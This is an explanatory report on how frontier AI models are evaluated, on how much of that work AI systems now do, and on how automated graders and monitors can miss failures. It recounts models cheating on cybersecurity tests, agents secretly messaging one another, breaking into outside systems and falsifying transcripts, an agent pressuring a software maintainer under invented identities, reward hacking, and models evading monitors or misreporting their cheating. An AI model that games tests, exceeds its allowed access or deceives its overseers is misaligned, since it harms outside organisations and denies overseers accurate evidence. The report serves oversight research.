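# Human oversight of frontier AI evaluation and the risks of handing it to AI systems

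## How frontier models are evaluated and how much of the work AI now does

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test each new model for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before release, and keep testing it afterwards. These structured tests are called evaluations. Some measure capability, or what a model can do, such as break into a computer system. Others measure behaviour, or what it tends to do, such as lie about having finished a job. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks that can exceed 200 pages.

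People once did almost all of this work, except for scoring answers that a simple script could check. AI models now do much of it, including inventing test scenarios, repairing the testing software, grading answers and helping to analyse the results. Sometimes the model doing this work is also the one being tested. The people responsible for the outcome see only a small part of the evidence first-hand.

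### Oversight, control and supervision by exception

Oversight means that people can find out what an AI system has done, judge it, and act on their judgement. Control is narrower and covers measures that prevent or contain harmful actions whether or not anybody understands the system, such as running the model on a sealed-off computer, limiting its permissions, or using a monitor to block commands before they run. A company may have tight control over a model with very little idea of why it behaves as it does, and an evaluator may understand a model's faults but have no power to delay its release. Evaluations mostly serve oversight, because they produce evidence that people use to make decisions. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise models that outperform them, usually with help from other AI.

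The simplest form of oversight is a human in the loop, where a person must review or approve a step before it counts. People can't review millions of steps, so companies turn to supervision by exception, in which software checks every step and passes the suspicious ones to a person.

Figures published by Anthropic show how little of its AI agents' work automated monitoring passes on to people. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line) were doing research and engineering on its busiest internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another automated system then reviews the transcripts, which are full records of each run, including the prompts, any visible reasoning text, the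 model's actions and its outputs. This system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagging rate at one or two transcripts per thousand. If both figures count transcripts in the same way, the agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and the system sends one in every one to two million to a person.

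Those agents were doing real work rather than being tested, but evaluators have come to depend on the same kind of filter. Its weakness is that probably nobody will read a case the software does not flag.

### From threat to release

The biological-weapons evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, is a good example because people still did much of the work. Mythos Preview was then Anthropic's most capable model, and the company gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the procedure.

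Evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and what help they would need. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes two relevant ones. One concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who might use a model to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The other concerns expert-backed teams with moderate resources who might make a new one that could do far more damage than COVID-19. People choose and word these threats, and AI seems to have changed this step least. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that when OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings, high-level planning remained rare.

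Specialists then turn the threat into tasks, because they know which steps of the real process are hard. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used expert red teaming, in which specialists probed the model for dangerous abilities and compared its help with what other sources and human experts of varying ability could offer. The company also ran uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. In one trial, biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios on paper, and Anthropic assessed whether the plans were feasible. The remaining evaluations were automated tests of knowledge and skill.

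The handover has gone further in tests of behaviour. Anthropic relies heavily on automated audits, in which an AI model invents scenarios, probes the model under test and scores its behaviour. People used to write each scenario themselves, but now they write the instructions that the AI model uses to create them. These audits covered thousands of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

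The tasks also need a harness, the software that runs a test, gives the model its tools and records the result. Scores depend on the harness. When Anthropic's staff ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks at a computer's command line, the model passed 57.5% of attempts in one harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own. An experimental set-up more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance on one automated test of research skill. A bug in the harness can therefore look like a weakness in the model, and a dangerous model can seem harmless because a tool failed to load. Engineers used to build and fix this software themselves. Coding agents now share the work, though not yet reliably. At OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, agents succeeded in only 29% of attempts to build environments (the simulated settings in which a model works) for training and evaluation, according to a Russian account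 of the company's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Running the model on tests takes few people. Anthropic tests several snapshots, which are versions of the model from different points in its training. Some are "helpful-only" versions, without the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide the model's capabilities. For the automated biology tests, the company reports the highest score that any snapshot reached. The parts that involve people are slower. For Mythos Preview, red teaming and uplift trials took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot, then relied on the automated tests to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model.

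Repeating a test does not fix every problem with it. A model may recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better, a thousand runs can all be misleading in the same way.

The next step is grading. A script can check whether a program works or a multiple-choice answer is right. People used to grade looser outputs, such as a plan or a long conversation, and they still made the important judgements in the Mythos Preview trials. They found that no participant had produced a catastrophic scenario without critical shortcomings, while experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. Elsewhere, looser outputs are usually graded by an AI grader, a model that scores or labels another model's output. Researchers often call it an LLM (large language model) judge.

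Two measures of such a grader's quality are its sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless transcripts it flags. If 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a real failure, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 9 of the failures and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless transcripts. A person who reads every flagged transcript finds a real failure in about one of every twelve, which is tedious and invites skimming. They never see the tenth failure, because the grader didn't flag it. Adding another grader helps only if it errs on different cases. When two evaluators make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce, their errors are correlated, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

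Evaluators traditionally read transcripts to find out why a model got the score it did. Now an AI model usually reads them first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes one such review, done before Mythos 5 was released in June 2026. Claude screened 886 everyday sessions in which staff had used a near-final version of the model, once for plain problems that looked fixable and once for things a competent employee would not have done. People then sorted what was left into six patterns of failure. They had also chosen the wording of the two screens, but Claude decided which sessions deserved a closer look.

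The results then go into a summary for the people who decide, and AI now helps with this step too. Opus 4.6 helped to analyse its own test results. According to the wiki jc-aiwiki, in May Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the alignment section of Claude Opus 4.8's system card and gave it access to the company's internal Slack messages. Alignment is how far a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend.

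People still decide whether to release a model, but it is becoming harder for them to point to a clear result. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6, specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy made the decision. The model had passed most of the thresholds in Anthropic's short automated tests of research ability, so those tests could no longer show that it fell short of an entry-level researcher. The company relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. Two months later, for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that its judgements of capability relied increasingly on subjective impressions.

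### When the model repaired its own tests

The plainest public statement about this handover is in section 1.2.4.4 of the Opus 4.6 system card, "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic disclosed there that its staff, short of time, had relied heavily on Opus 4.6, through the coding agent Claude Code, to debug the software that was testing it and to help interpret the results.

The company itself acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure used to measure it. A small change to a scoring script could turn failed runs into time-outs, and a change to a filter could drop the transcripts in which the model behaved worst. An engineer in a hurry might mistake either change for a sensible repair.

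Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case because it considered models trained under its current practices unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

Critics replied that the lack of evidence of tampering proves little, because the search ran partly on infrastructure that the model had helped repair. If Opus 4.6 had tampered with its tests, one would expect a clean result.

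The objection is fair, but it does not undermine all of Anthropic's evidence. The company also drew on reports from staff who had used the model, studies of its internal workings, and outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, not all of whose work ran through the same software. But Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, could conclude little because the model so often recognised the tests. The claim about training practices depends on how earlier models appeared in similar tests, not on the Opus 4.6 results.

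Both of Anthropic's reasons concern a model with bad goals. They leave out the risk that a model without such goals makes an ordinary mistake in a harness that nobody then checks, which may matter more in the near term. Anthropic warned of this in the same passage, writing that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" as models improve and schedules stay tight. It wrote that it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but did not say there what the mitigations were.

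Later disclosures touch on the same worry. The April system card for Mythos Preview has no section under that heading, but it does include a related admission that Anthropic discovered oversights late in its evaluation process. These put the company at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and of trusting too much in the monitoring of its reasoning, and it was not confident it had found all such problems. For Mythos 5.2, in November, the published criticism centred on judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in the newsletter thezvi, wrote that the assessments against the scaling policy remained "a function of vibes", with a lot of data and no clear account of which number would have changed the verdict. Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic argues for each model's safety by describing what has changed since the previous one. That may be unavoidable when releases are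 so frequent, but an old argument can survive a long series of small changes without anybody re-examining it.

The closest comparable information for OpenAI is about who came up with the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released the same month. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that researchers in safety and post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes a model's behavior) credited people with all the main ideas and said models helped carry them out. Their account doesn't establish how closely people checked the way those ideas were carried out, which is where the Opus 4.6 problem arose.

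### How much research AI does

AI systems are doing more of the work of AI development, including evaluation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

The estimate takes the term "led" from a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy with no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI collaborates, meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it leads, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint, more than 90% of the work was at the collaborating or leading level, and Claude had not reached full autonomy in any measured area. The 26% is therefore the share of work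 that Claude led under human supervision, not its share of the company's discoveries.

Anthropic built the index, which measures how much work AI does, by having its own models rate internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. As part of its response, Anthropic plans to bring in embedded evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor figures like this one. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who have almost as much access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee does.

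OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete, on their own, the research tasks that staff delegate to them. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved, so some of the rise could come from people choosing tasks better. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all work, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI has automated more.

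The averages also combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs and 72% of technical questions, but in only 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that serve models to users. The 29% for training and evaluation environments is near the bottom of the range, which is a concern for anyone who hopes to hand over the construction of tests. Failures can also be hard to recognize, as TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* explains, because assignments that seem complete can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

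The documented time that people at OpenAI spent working on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, through new hires and researchers who moved over from other areas. Their share of the work is nevertheless falling, because the agents' output has grown faster.

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Anthropic redacted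 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers, so readers cannot retrace how METR reached its conclusions.

The estimate affects evaluation because one of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz objected that the point estimate of the speed-up was 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so nobody could rule out a factor of 2. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in its share-offering documents that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. When a threshold falls within the margin of error, someone has to judge whether it has been crossed.

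### Why developers delegate

Volume is the most obvious reason. Anthropic's score for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 real programming problems, is an average over 25 trials, which makes 12,500 transcripts for one model on one benchmark. At ten minutes each, one person would need a full working year to read them. Even ten minutes is optimistic, because one prompt that Anthropic tried on this test told the model to use its tools more than 100 times if possible, and every use lengthens the transcript. Longer runs take even more time to read. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based mainly at Princeton gave agents six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, then spent over a hundred hours on the logs, or about fifty hours per run. The effort was worthwhile because the researchers learned how the agents had gone wrong.

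Release schedules leave no time for reading on that scale. Anthropic dated its system cards 7 April 2026 for Mythos Preview, 28 May for Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026) and, twelve days later, 9 June for Mythos 5. Before it let staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, the company set aside 24 hours to review the model's alignment. It had not taken this precaution before, but a team can read only a sample in 24 hours. Human review of code has also become the bottleneck in the company's ordinary engineering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

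The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, so AI labour is not cheap at this scale. The main benefit to a developer is flexibility. It can start another thousand graders in an afternoon and switch them off at night, whereas few specialists can judge a virology protocol, and those who can have other jobs.

AI graders also have the advantage of consistency, whereas human assessments vary with the assessor. Anthropic called its own staff's reports on Mythos Preview's strengths and weaknesses "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable", and the Princeton team conceded that its expert reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. An AI grader can apply the same rubric every time, and a developer can rerun it on last year's model for a like-for-like comparison, which makes it easier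 to track change between releases. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy. If the grader misreads one kind of failure, it will tend to do so throughout, and averaging over 12,500 transcripts will not remove the error.

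## What people find when they read the evidence themselves

A test score usually records whether a model reached its goal, but not how. A model that finds the answer on the internet gets the same mark as one that solves the problem, and a model that attacks the testing software before failing gets the same zero as one that simply fails. Someone has to read the transcript to tell them apart. This mattered for more than scoring in 2026, when models under test broke into the systems of outside organisations and about three months passed before anyone knew of the earliest cases.

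### Cheating that a score can hide

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models cheat in cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers, while keeping to limits on what it may attack and how. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside those limits to take a shortcut, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

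All five models in the study cheated in some of their runs. AISI ran each model 475 times, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which would be about 67 runs. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines outside the exercise, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concluded that the details of a model's training affect cheating more than its ability does.

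AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for every capability result the institute publishes, to make sure that cheating has not inflated it. To measure how common cheating was across 2,375 runs, they used an AI monitor that read each model's reasoning and actions and labelled both whole runs and single steps. They revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had already found to estimate how much it missed. Because it does miss some, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

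The monitor's measured miss rate covers only the kinds of cheating that people had already caught, so nobody can work out from it how often the monitor would miss a kind that no reader has seen yet. The same caution applies to AISI's statement that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published results.

Asking the model about its behavior takes less effort than reading the transcripts, but it works badly. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not reliably acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model admitted the action but presented it as allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. The models' reasoning text was also weak evidence. Models often cheated without writing anything about it, and Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely left any reasoning for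 the steps where it cheated. In other transcripts, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

In one test, staff made a set-up mistake that left the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Judged by its score alone, the run would have looked like any other failure.

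### Incidents that began inside evaluations

That summer three organisations disclosed more serious incidents. All began in cybersecurity evaluations for which staff had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

The largest involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the events in a technical report. Its agents had no permission to communicate with one another, but in May some agents in training runs began leaving notes in a shared store of software packages. Some also found a way through the store to the internet. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing both. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network scanning, which responders traced to an evaluation called ExploitGym, whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the store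 had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the store offline and closed the gaps they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents set up a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

People at OpenAI had seen part of the evidence three times before the break-in, but nobody had put the parts together. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident response leaders did not grasp the message board's significance in early July, and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

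AI found the break-in first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data, and that a correlation among those signals exposed the intruder within days. AI agents then rebuilt the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would usually have taken people days. The company first tried commercial models for this, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it still did not know whose model had attacked it.

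People at the two companies found the answer by sharing what they knew. On 19 July, another alert at OpenAI, about activity in its own systems, led responders to files that the agents had stored outside the company. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. This was nine days after the break-in began and almost eight weeks after an OpenAI team had first seen an agent using the message board.

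OpenAI then let in outside investigators, who spent six days on the premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. Based on the agents' reasoning, the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it, often because they had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI's account instead describes agents that went looking for solutions to steal. The difference matters because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

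The agents also believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each flag. Many therefore looked for ways to falsify the transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified passages. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, described these passages as easy-to-notice tests. Even so, anyone who relies on transcripts now has to consider whether the model could have altered them.

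AI agents did much of this reading. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues write that they had to delegate heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents". They used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Some misreadings went uncorrected for a while. The investigators first thought a word that kept recurring in the messages referred to a phase of some joint project. They found out only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised a good deal of the cheating.

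OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff stopped all cyber evaluations that day and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environments, had noticed the incidents, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

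The search of 141,006 runs took two days. People could not have read that many in that time, so software must have done most of the sifting, though Anthropic does not say how it divided the work. The three months before the search were lost because nobody had decided to look. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that, although it monitored some high-risk evaluations, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

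Reading the runs closely also showed differences in the three models' behaviour that a record of the break-ins alone would have hidden. Anthropic's prompt told all three that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In all four runs of one incident, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model stopped after working out that it had broken into something real. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

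The company's diagnosis changed as it kept studying the transcripts. On 30 July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August it described two alignment failures as well as the operational one: the models had interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing what suited the task, and they had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal.

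AISI caught its own incident fastest. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers an evaluation of seven models over 122 runs, in which staff had deliberately allowed internet access. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic. The evaluation team started reading the evidence within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. Automated scanning and expert reading together then found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier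 that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

No score or AI grader alerted anyone to these incidents. OpenAI had an automated reviewer in its products but did not use it in the ExploitGym evaluation. When the company later ran it over some of the transcripts, it found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. People had to decide what to watch and then understand what an alert meant.

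### Failures that nobody had defined

An automated reviewer also needs a description of what counts as a failure. Before July, AISI had not told its agents to leave strangers alone, because it was not clear that trained models needed to be told. Its staff had never seen a model try to manipulate a real person during a test, so a rubric written the week before would probably not have included that behavior.

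Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They had built a tool that helps people create AI graders. It suggests criteria, drafts several graders, asks the user to mark a sample of outputs as good or bad, and keeps the graders that agree most closely with the user. When nine practitioners tried it, the researchers noticed that people need criteria to grade outputs but find out what their criteria are by grading. Some participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not foreseen. Others reinterpreted an existing criterion once they saw what the model tended to produce.

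The study was small and dealt with ordinary applications of language models, so it can't be used to estimate how often a safety rubric misses something. But the same mechanism applies to safety rubrics. Suppose a rubric for coding agents asks whether the agent deleted files without permission and whether it lied about its test results. An agent that does half the job and explains the rest away passes both checks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes similar behaviour in Opus 4.6, which often rationalised an incomplete solution in its reasoning as "directionally correct", or as unlikely to affect the program's main function. METR reported this as an observation and gave no rate.

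Once a person has recognised a new kind of failure, AI is well suited to counting it. After the July incident, OpenAI knew what the behaviour looked like, so it improved its automated searches and ran them over millions of past runs. However, a developer that revises its rubric has to grade the old transcripts again before it can compare one release with the next.

People also reject correct findings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

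### When the tests run out

A benchmark is saturated when models pass so much of it that it no longer separates them. A score then shows only the minimum a model can do, so evaluators turn to human judgement about how much more it is capable of. For this reason, Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 relied on the survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job.

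METR looked at how Anthropic had arrived at a final count of none of the 16 respondents. The survey asked whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools. Five respondents had first said yes, of whom three thought it was likely and two thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

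There may have been a good reason to follow up. The threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy requires sustained, independent work over long periods, and an employee impressed by a model's speed on short tasks could easily have misread the question. But people who answered no could have misread it too, and if nobody went back to them, the follow-up could only reduce the number of yes answers. METR raised the possibility that the follow-up had pressured the five to change their minds, but could not judge how much this mattered without a fuller description of the process. All 16 respondents also worked for Anthropic, whose model was under review. Even a well-run survey of this kind collects opinions about what a model could do, without testing whether the model can do it.

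In the system card for the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic explains in the Opus 4.6 card that it did this so that compliance with its policy would not depend on such subjective assessments. A sabotage risk report argues that a model is unlikely to take harmful actions of its own accord that contribute to a catastrophe. But when METR examined the report for Opus 4.6, the main evidence that the model's autonomous abilities were limited was again the survey of 16 people. METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities, and it believed stricter tests were still feasible.

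METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main disagreement was about whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough to detect a problem. One reason for doubt was that the model could probably tell that many of the scenarios were artificial (evaluation awareness). Another was that people had found misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 had, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. In separate long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. None of this amounts to a hidden plan, but if the assessment overlooked mild misbehaviour, it may also have overlooked something worse. METR therefore said it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was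 very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests.

METR's reviewers asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and learned a good deal from the answers. They learned from one that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more likely to expect undiscovered faults in the other experiments. From another answer, they learned that an automated scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

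METR's review had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic's check led only to wording changes on one minor point. METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence nobody has when first deciding whether to release a model.

In the November biology evaluation of Mythos 5.2, people worked with the model on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths, according to system card passages quoted by thezvi. Most of the figures rose. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.

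Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise revealed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant or treating a minor variation on existing work as a novelty. A multiple-choice biology test would not have exposed these failures, because the model had the knowledge but was weak at judging which parts of it mattered. This gap between knowledge and judgment mattered more to the release decision than the days saved, but it may not last long. Mowshowitz doubted that this method would give advance warning of somebody finding a way around these failings.

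### Why one inspection is not enough

A finding about one version of a model may not apply to the next, even within a single training run. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic observed that some snapshots did better in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others in tests of hacking or autonomy. Habits can change just as quickly. In February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding too many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic reports that it discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that had not yet picked up these habits. Probably no one would have thought to write a test for notes to a nonexistent reviewer, and someone who read the transcripts four days earlier would have found nothing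 wrong.

The precautions around a test also go out of date. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. After the July incident, it conceded that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

Over time, people may also be left without useful evidence to read. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that AISI published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. It examines which features of current models make oversight possible and identifies more than twenty ways those features could disappear.

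Readable reasoning matters most. Today's models work through hard problems in text that people can usually follow, but nothing guarantees that this will last. Changes in training could make the text less informative, and new designs could move the reasoning into internal calculations that never appear as words. Current systems also store memories as text, but future ones might store them as lists of numbers that no reader could interpret. If a model kept learning between sessions, the version that people had inspected would no longer be the one in use. Methods for examining a model's internal workings might eventually make up for some of these losses, but Taylor and colleagues do not consider these methods mature enough yet.

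These are informed forecasts, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether designs that reason without text will become dominant. Taylor (2026), giving a personal view, called present oversight decent ("Not great, not terrible"). But some of the erosion has already begun. The missing reasoning in Opus 4.7's cheating runs is one sign, and METR had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitors competently with their written reasoning turned off. Finding nothing wrong in a model's reasoning is weaker evidence if the model has begun to omit the steps a reader most needs to see. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track these properties and report when they change.

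## How layers of AI evaluators hide the source of a failure

Someone who reads a single transcript can often work out why that run went wrong. But a system card mostly reports averages over thousands of runs, and several AI evaluators affect each average. A change in any of these evaluators could shift an average from one release to the next and be mistaken for a change in the model being tested.

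Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used several layers of AI evaluators. Researchers spent many person-days writing several hundred "seed" instructions, each describing a worrying topic or situation. An auditor model, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual safeguards, turned each seed into a scenario, played the user and made up the results of any tools that Opus 4.6 tried to use. An AI classifier checked that the auditor was not being needlessly unrealistic. Opus 4.5 then scored each transcript on more than twenty qualities, and Anthropic averaged the scores over about 2,400 investigations. The grader's identity is slightly uncertain because one caption in the system card names Opus 4.5 and another names Opus 4. This is probably a slip, but a different grader would have produced different scores.

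### What can go wrong at each layer

A scenario writer can make a model look safer by hiding an opportunity to misbehave so well that the model misses it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a likely case in Petri, a public tool that Anthropic adapted from its internal audit. Staff made the scenarios more realistic, partly by moving the opportunity to later in the conversation and surrounding it with routine material. Several models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity altogether, which probably explains the change.

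Suppose a model misbehaves in a fifth of the scenarios where it notices the opportunity. It will misbehave 18 times if it notices the opportunity in 90 of 100 scenarios, but 12 times, a third fewer, if the same model notices it in only 60. The missed opportunities show up in transcripts where the model never opens the relevant file or email. An evaluator can correct for them by recording whether the model opened it in each run.

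The simulated user can also cause problems. Anthropic's auditor can write the first words of the tested model's answer to see how the model continues. Ordinary customers can't do that with Opus 4.6, so Anthropic adds a note telling the grader not to count the resulting behaviour towards many of its criteria. If an engineer deleted that note while tidying the prompt, Opus 4.6 would look worse, and a person reading only the transcripts would not find the cause because the evidence would be in the grader's instructions.

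Some faults are hidden because another layer corrects them. When Petri's auditor writes something implausible, the realism classifier sends it back to be rewritten before the model under test sees it. This improves the test but hides how often the auditor goes wrong, unless someone keeps the rejected drafts. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this effect masking. If an agent gets a share r of its work right, and a corrector fixes a share c of its errors, then the share of delivered work that is right is r + (1 − r) × c. With r at 67% and c at 70%, this comes to 90%. If r then falls 17 points to 50%, the delivered figure falls only five points, to 85%. Azevedo's results come from theory and simulated workflows, not from real audits.

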